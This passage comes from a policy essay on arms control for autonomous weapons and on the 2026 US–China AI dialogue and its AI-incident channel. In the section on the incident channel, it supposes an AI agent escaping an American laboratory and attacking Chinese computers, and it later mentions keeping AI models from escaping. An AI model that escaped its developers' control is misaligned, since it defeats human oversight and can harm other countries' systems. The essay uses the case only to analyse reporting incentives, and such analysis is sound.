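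Supporters reply that a treaty can change how non-members behave by making a weapon disreputable. Cluster munitions offer some evidence for this. The stigma discouraged the last American manufacturer, which stopped making them in 2016 although the United States had never joined the ban. But it did not stop the American government from sending Ukraine cluster shells from its old stocks in 2023, when Ukraine was at war and short of ammunition.

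A treaty among willing states would not reassure Ukraine about Russia, but it could still settle definitions, stop companies in member countries from selling forbidden weapons, and give members practice at inspecting one another.

### The case against binding rules

Russia's argument that existing law is enough has some force. The laws of war already require an army, whatever weapon it uses, to distinguish fighters from civilians, to avoid attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, and to take precautions. A commander who sends out a machine that cannot tell soldiers from civilians is already breaking the law.

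Most governments in Geneva replied that these laws were not written for machines that choose targets. A commander judges whether an attack would be excessive in a particular situation at a particular time, and it is unclear under existing law how far in advance he may make that judgement. If he activates a weapon on Monday and it attacks on Thursday, the situation he judged may have changed.

Existing law also does little to prevent two automated fleets from starting a war by accident, which is the harm that gives rival states the best reason to negotiate. The law mostly protects people caught up in a war. If software makes two warships fire at each other, both ships may be lawful targets. Russia's argument is therefore stronger for harm to civilians than for escalation, which harms both sides.

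Some governments also object that there is no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. A broad definition would cover the missile defences that protect ships, which almost every navy wants to keep, while China's narrow one would cover almost nothing. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed rules that don't require diplomats to agree on a single definition. They would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those designed to attack people. For the rest, they would limit targets, area and duration, and require human supervision. Ship defences would remain legal, but diplomats would still have to decide whether the rules cover targeting software such as Maven.

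Diplomats usually settle definitions during negotiations, because they are much of what is being negotiated. A state that refuses to start until everyone agrees on a definition can delay the talks for as long as it likes.

The objection to a treaty that is hardest to answer is that rivals would cheat, since inspectors have no sure way to confirm that a person is still making the decisions. But the voluntary norms that the United States prefers are no easier to check, so if cheating makes a treaty worthless, it should make those norms worthless too.

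A defender of the American position could answer that a country with independent courts and a free press may have to obey a treaty that its rival quietly ignores, but can drop a voluntary norm as soon as the rival does. This is a good argument for a treaty that members can leave quickly, or one that covers only weapons where a cheat would gain little, but a weaker argument for having no treaty at all.

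### A channel for AI incidents

The United States and China also hold separate talks about AI in general. They held a first dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents.

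The White House and Chinese announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. The main differences are that the White House calls AI "super intelligence" and expected the next round "by November 2026", whereas China expected it "in November 2026".

Neither announcement defines an incident. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it is unclear what would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

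玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, points to the same gaps. It argues that the channel must not remain a verbal promise, and that the two countries should agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents they must report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens to a government that fails to report. Agreed consequences for failing to report would turn the channel into something like an enforceable agreement, but neither government has publicly offered them.

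A government has good reasons to keep quiet about an incident. If an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory, reporting it would embarrass the United States and reveal to China something about what American models can do. But if the agent then attacks Chinese computers, China may mistake this for a deliberate attack by the American government. It would then be in America's interest to warn China promptly, even without a penalty for silence. The channel is therefore more likely to work for incidents that cross the border than for accidents that a government thinks it can hide.

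The same summit produced a plan for the two armed forces to sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum might do more to prevent an accidental war, but only if there is time to call and the other side answers. A telephone line is useless in an exchange that is over in 15 seconds. And after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

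### What happened in November

Bessent had raised expectations for the November round in a speech on 10 November, when he said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

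The leaders then met and produced the "minimum guardrails" that Trump did not define. Five days later, the Chinese business publication Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still said the next dialogue was scheduled for November. By early December, neither government seems to have announced that a separate round took place, or what came of it.

Trump's wish to preserve American leadership in AI is one obstacle. In September he gave it as his reason for being reluctant to add guardrails. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Three days before the meeting, his government had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. A government that wants to stay ahead is unlikely to accept limits just because its rival does.

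Disputes that have nothing to do with AI could also end the talks. Davenport recalls that in July 2024 China broke off talks on reducing nuclear risks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. In May 2026 Trump was holding back a new package of arms for Taiwan and called it "a very good negotiating chip". The AI dialogue is also at a disadvantage because it started inside a trade negotiation.

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing in July, blame the failure of the May 2024 talks on AI between the US and China in Geneva on the choice of delegates. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted into politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander want both governments to send senior officials together with people who understand the technology.

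They also think the dialogue should be an exchange of information rather than a negotiation. Each country would explain how it tests its models and keeps them under control, and each would adopt whatever it found useful. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants more, including agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities.

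Exchanging advice, the more modest approach, is easier to start and harder to wreck because neither side has to trust the other. It suits precautions a country would want anyway, such as keeping a person in charge of nuclear weapons or stopping its own AI models from escaping. But it would not persuade either country to give up an advantage it thinks it needs. An army that delegates decisions to AI because it fears being slower than its rival already knows how to keep a human in the loop, so advice would not remove its reason for delegating.
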